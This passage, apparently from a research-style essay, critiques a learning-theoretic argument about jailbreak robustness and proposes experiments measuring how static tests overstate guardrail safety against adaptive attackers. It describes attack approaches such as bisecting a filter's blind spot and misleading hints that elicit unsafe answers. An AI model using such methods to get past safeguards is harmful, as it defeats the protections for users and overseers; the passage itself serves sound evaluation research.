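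The learning-rate gap explains little of these results, because it depends only on the hypothesis class and the number of training examples, and several of the differences above arise within a single model. The self-reminder and spotlighting left Llama's weights unchanged, yet their adaptive failure rates were 16% and 31%. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that experts took five hours to obtain answers about biological misuse and ten minutes to obtain other harmful content. The UK AI Security Institute observed the same kind of variation within one model, and notes that some monitors cover only certain kinds of request. The gap gives a single number per class, so it cannot predict both the five hours and the ten minutes.

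### Whether anyone could measure the learning-rate gap

Testing directly whether i.i.d. evaluations overstate robustness more for models with larger gaps would require knowing the gap for each model. The first difficulty is calculating the Littlestone dimension.

For a small class, one could find the deepest mistake tree by writing out a table with a row for every input and a column for every rule, then trying every input at every node. With $N$ rules, the tree is at most $\log_2 N$ levels deep, so with $M$ inputs the search takes roughly $(2M)^{\log_2 N}$ steps. For a thousand inputs and a thousand rules, that is about $10^{33}$ steps.

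Much faster methods probably don't exist in general, based on results reviewed in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025). Frances and Litman showed in 1998 that no learner can achieve the optimal mistake bound in polynomial time. Manurangsi and Rubinstein showed in 2017 that even approximating the Littlestone dimension to within a constant factor takes more than polynomial time if the exponential time hypothesis is true. This widely believed conjecture says that certain logic problems have no algorithm much faster than trying every possibility.

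Such results concern the hardest tables, and some classes, such as spam cut-offs on a grid, are easy. Counting the rules in a class also gives an upper bound. A guardrail with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each has at most $2^{128\text{ billion}}$ settings, so its Littlestone dimension is at most 128 billion. But with that value, bringing regret per example down to 0.01 would take about $10^{15}$ examples, ignoring constants, so the bound is useless for any realistic training set.

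A more basic problem is that the gap for a large network may be close to zero, as it is for the class of all possible rules. Suppose a guardrail has $T$ training examples, and its model class could fit any labels on some set of $100T$ inputs. This is a modest assumption for a few thousand examples and billions of weights. If each input in the set has a coin-flip label, about 99.5% of $T$ random draws from the set are inputs the learner has not seen before, so the i.i.d. regret is at least about 0.4975 per example.

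No adversary can force more than 0.5, so the learning-rate gap is at most about 0.0025. With $C = 2$, the proposed bound would mean that the i.i.d. evaluation overstates the guardrail's robustness by at most half a percentage point against any attacker. The rises of 8 to 40 points in Bayoumi and colleagues' study come from different systems and aren't exact measures of overstatement, but they make such a small limit hard to believe.

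### The argument from computational hardness

Spelda and Stritecky use the hardness of computing the Littlestone dimension to argue that attackers will find it hard to break a language model's safety in a predictable way. They describe answering a restricted request as an online learning problem. At each step, the model decides whether a candidate token belongs in its answer, and the decision is a mistake if it disagrees with the safest answer the model could have given. In the worst case, the number of mistakes is at least the Littlestone dimension of the class of safe answers.

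Since no one can efficiently approximate this dimension, they conclude that neither a responsible user nor an attacker can predict how many mistakes the model will make. They call this safety symmetry and think it favours defenders, who can test and repair the model, as long as attackers don't know the safe answers. They therefore suggest that developers collect the public's preferences openly but keep the answers used in training private.

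The argument relies on worst-case hardness, which doesn't show that the dimension is hard to compute for any particular model's class of safe answers. Even if it is, an attacker doesn't need to know the dimension. The spammer who found a filter's blind spot by bisection never calculated one, and the UK AI Security Institute's experts broke every system they tested. Spelda and Stritecky accept that attacks remain possible. They claim only that it is computationally hard to make a model precisely contradict its preferred safe answers, but most attackers would be satisfied with any useful harmful answer.

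The number of token mistakes is also a poor measure of safety. A paraphrase of the safest answer may differ from it in nearly every token, while adding or removing one "not" can make an answer dangerous. Spelda and Stritecky themselves judge one model answer safe even though it differs considerably from their preferred sentence.

Their demonstrations consist of six single prompts to four models. They treat a harmless question about the Littlestone dimension as if it were restricted, and take the length of the preferred answer, 13 tokens, as the mistake bound. But a class containing only that answer has Littlestone dimension 0, and a class with dimension 13 must contain at least 8,192 different answers.

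When the researchers attached a paper containing the sentence, the models answered as predicted. This shows that a model can repeat text it has been given, which has little to do with computational hardness. In another demonstration, a false hint led a model to give an answer that the researchers class as unsafe. They present this as a case where the attacker already knows the safe answer, but it also shows that an attacker needs to calculate little.

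### An experiment to test the prediction

A direct test needs models from classes whose learning-rate gaps are known and differ. Researchers could use a guardrail that blocks any prompt scoring above a cut-off, keeping the scoring network fixed and choosing the cut-off from a grid of either $2^4$ or $2^{20}$ values. Both classes have VC dimension 1, but their Littlestone dimensions are 4 and 20. If the adversarial rate is $\sqrt{\mathrm{Ldim}/T}$ and the i.i.d. rate is $\sqrt{\mathrm{VC}/T}$, the gap between them is about three and a half times as large for the finer grid.

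The researchers would train both versions on the same random prompts, measure their i.i.d. failure rates on fresh prompts, and then have the same attackers make an equal number of attempts on each. They would repeat this with many training samples and several intermediate grids. If the learning-rate gap predicts the overstatement, versions with finer grids should be noticeably easier to attack relative to their i.i.d. failure rates.

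A finer grid of cut-offs probably won't make attacks succeed more often. Once the grids are reasonably fine, the cut-offs chosen from them will be almost identical, and an attacker who can reword a harmful prompt to score far below all of them will succeed equally often. A coarse grid might even do worse, because it may not contain a good cut-off.

This experiment isolates the gap but covers only very simple classes. For whole networks, researchers could measure a practical substitute. They would let a guardrail update on a stream of random prompts and, separately, on a stream from an adaptive attacker. For each stream, they would count how many more mistakes the guardrail made than a version trained afterwards on the full stream, then compare the two counts. This comparison would cover only one learner and one adversary, while the learning-rate gap involves the best possible learner and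 the worst possible adversary, so the substitute could be larger or smaller than the gap.

They would then take a frozen copy of each guardrail from before the updates and use a different attacker to measure how far i.i.d. evaluation overstates its robustness. Using the same attacker twice could make the two measurements correlate simply because some guardrails are weak against that attacker. The substitute would be useful if adding it to i.i.d. failure rates and static scores improved forecasts of the overstatement for new guardrails.

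The attack tests could follow *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which submits each request to the same system in its original and altered forms. Researchers would still need a random sample of ordinary prompts to estimate the i.i.d. failure rate. Human reviewers should also check a sample of the automated judge's verdicts separately for each number of attempts, because each additional attempt gives the judge another chance to mark a safe response as a failure.

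At the 5% significance level, a test needs about 29 guardrails to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, and about 85 to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Bayoumi and colleagues needed about 165 hours on one consumer graphics card to attack eight combinations of model and defence. At that rate, attacking 85 small guardrails would take about 1,750 hours, or ten weeks, on one card. The updating runs would take additional time.

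Two searches for studies comparing static and adaptive tests found no experiment of this kind. Neither search was specifically for measurements of regret, so such an experiment may exist.
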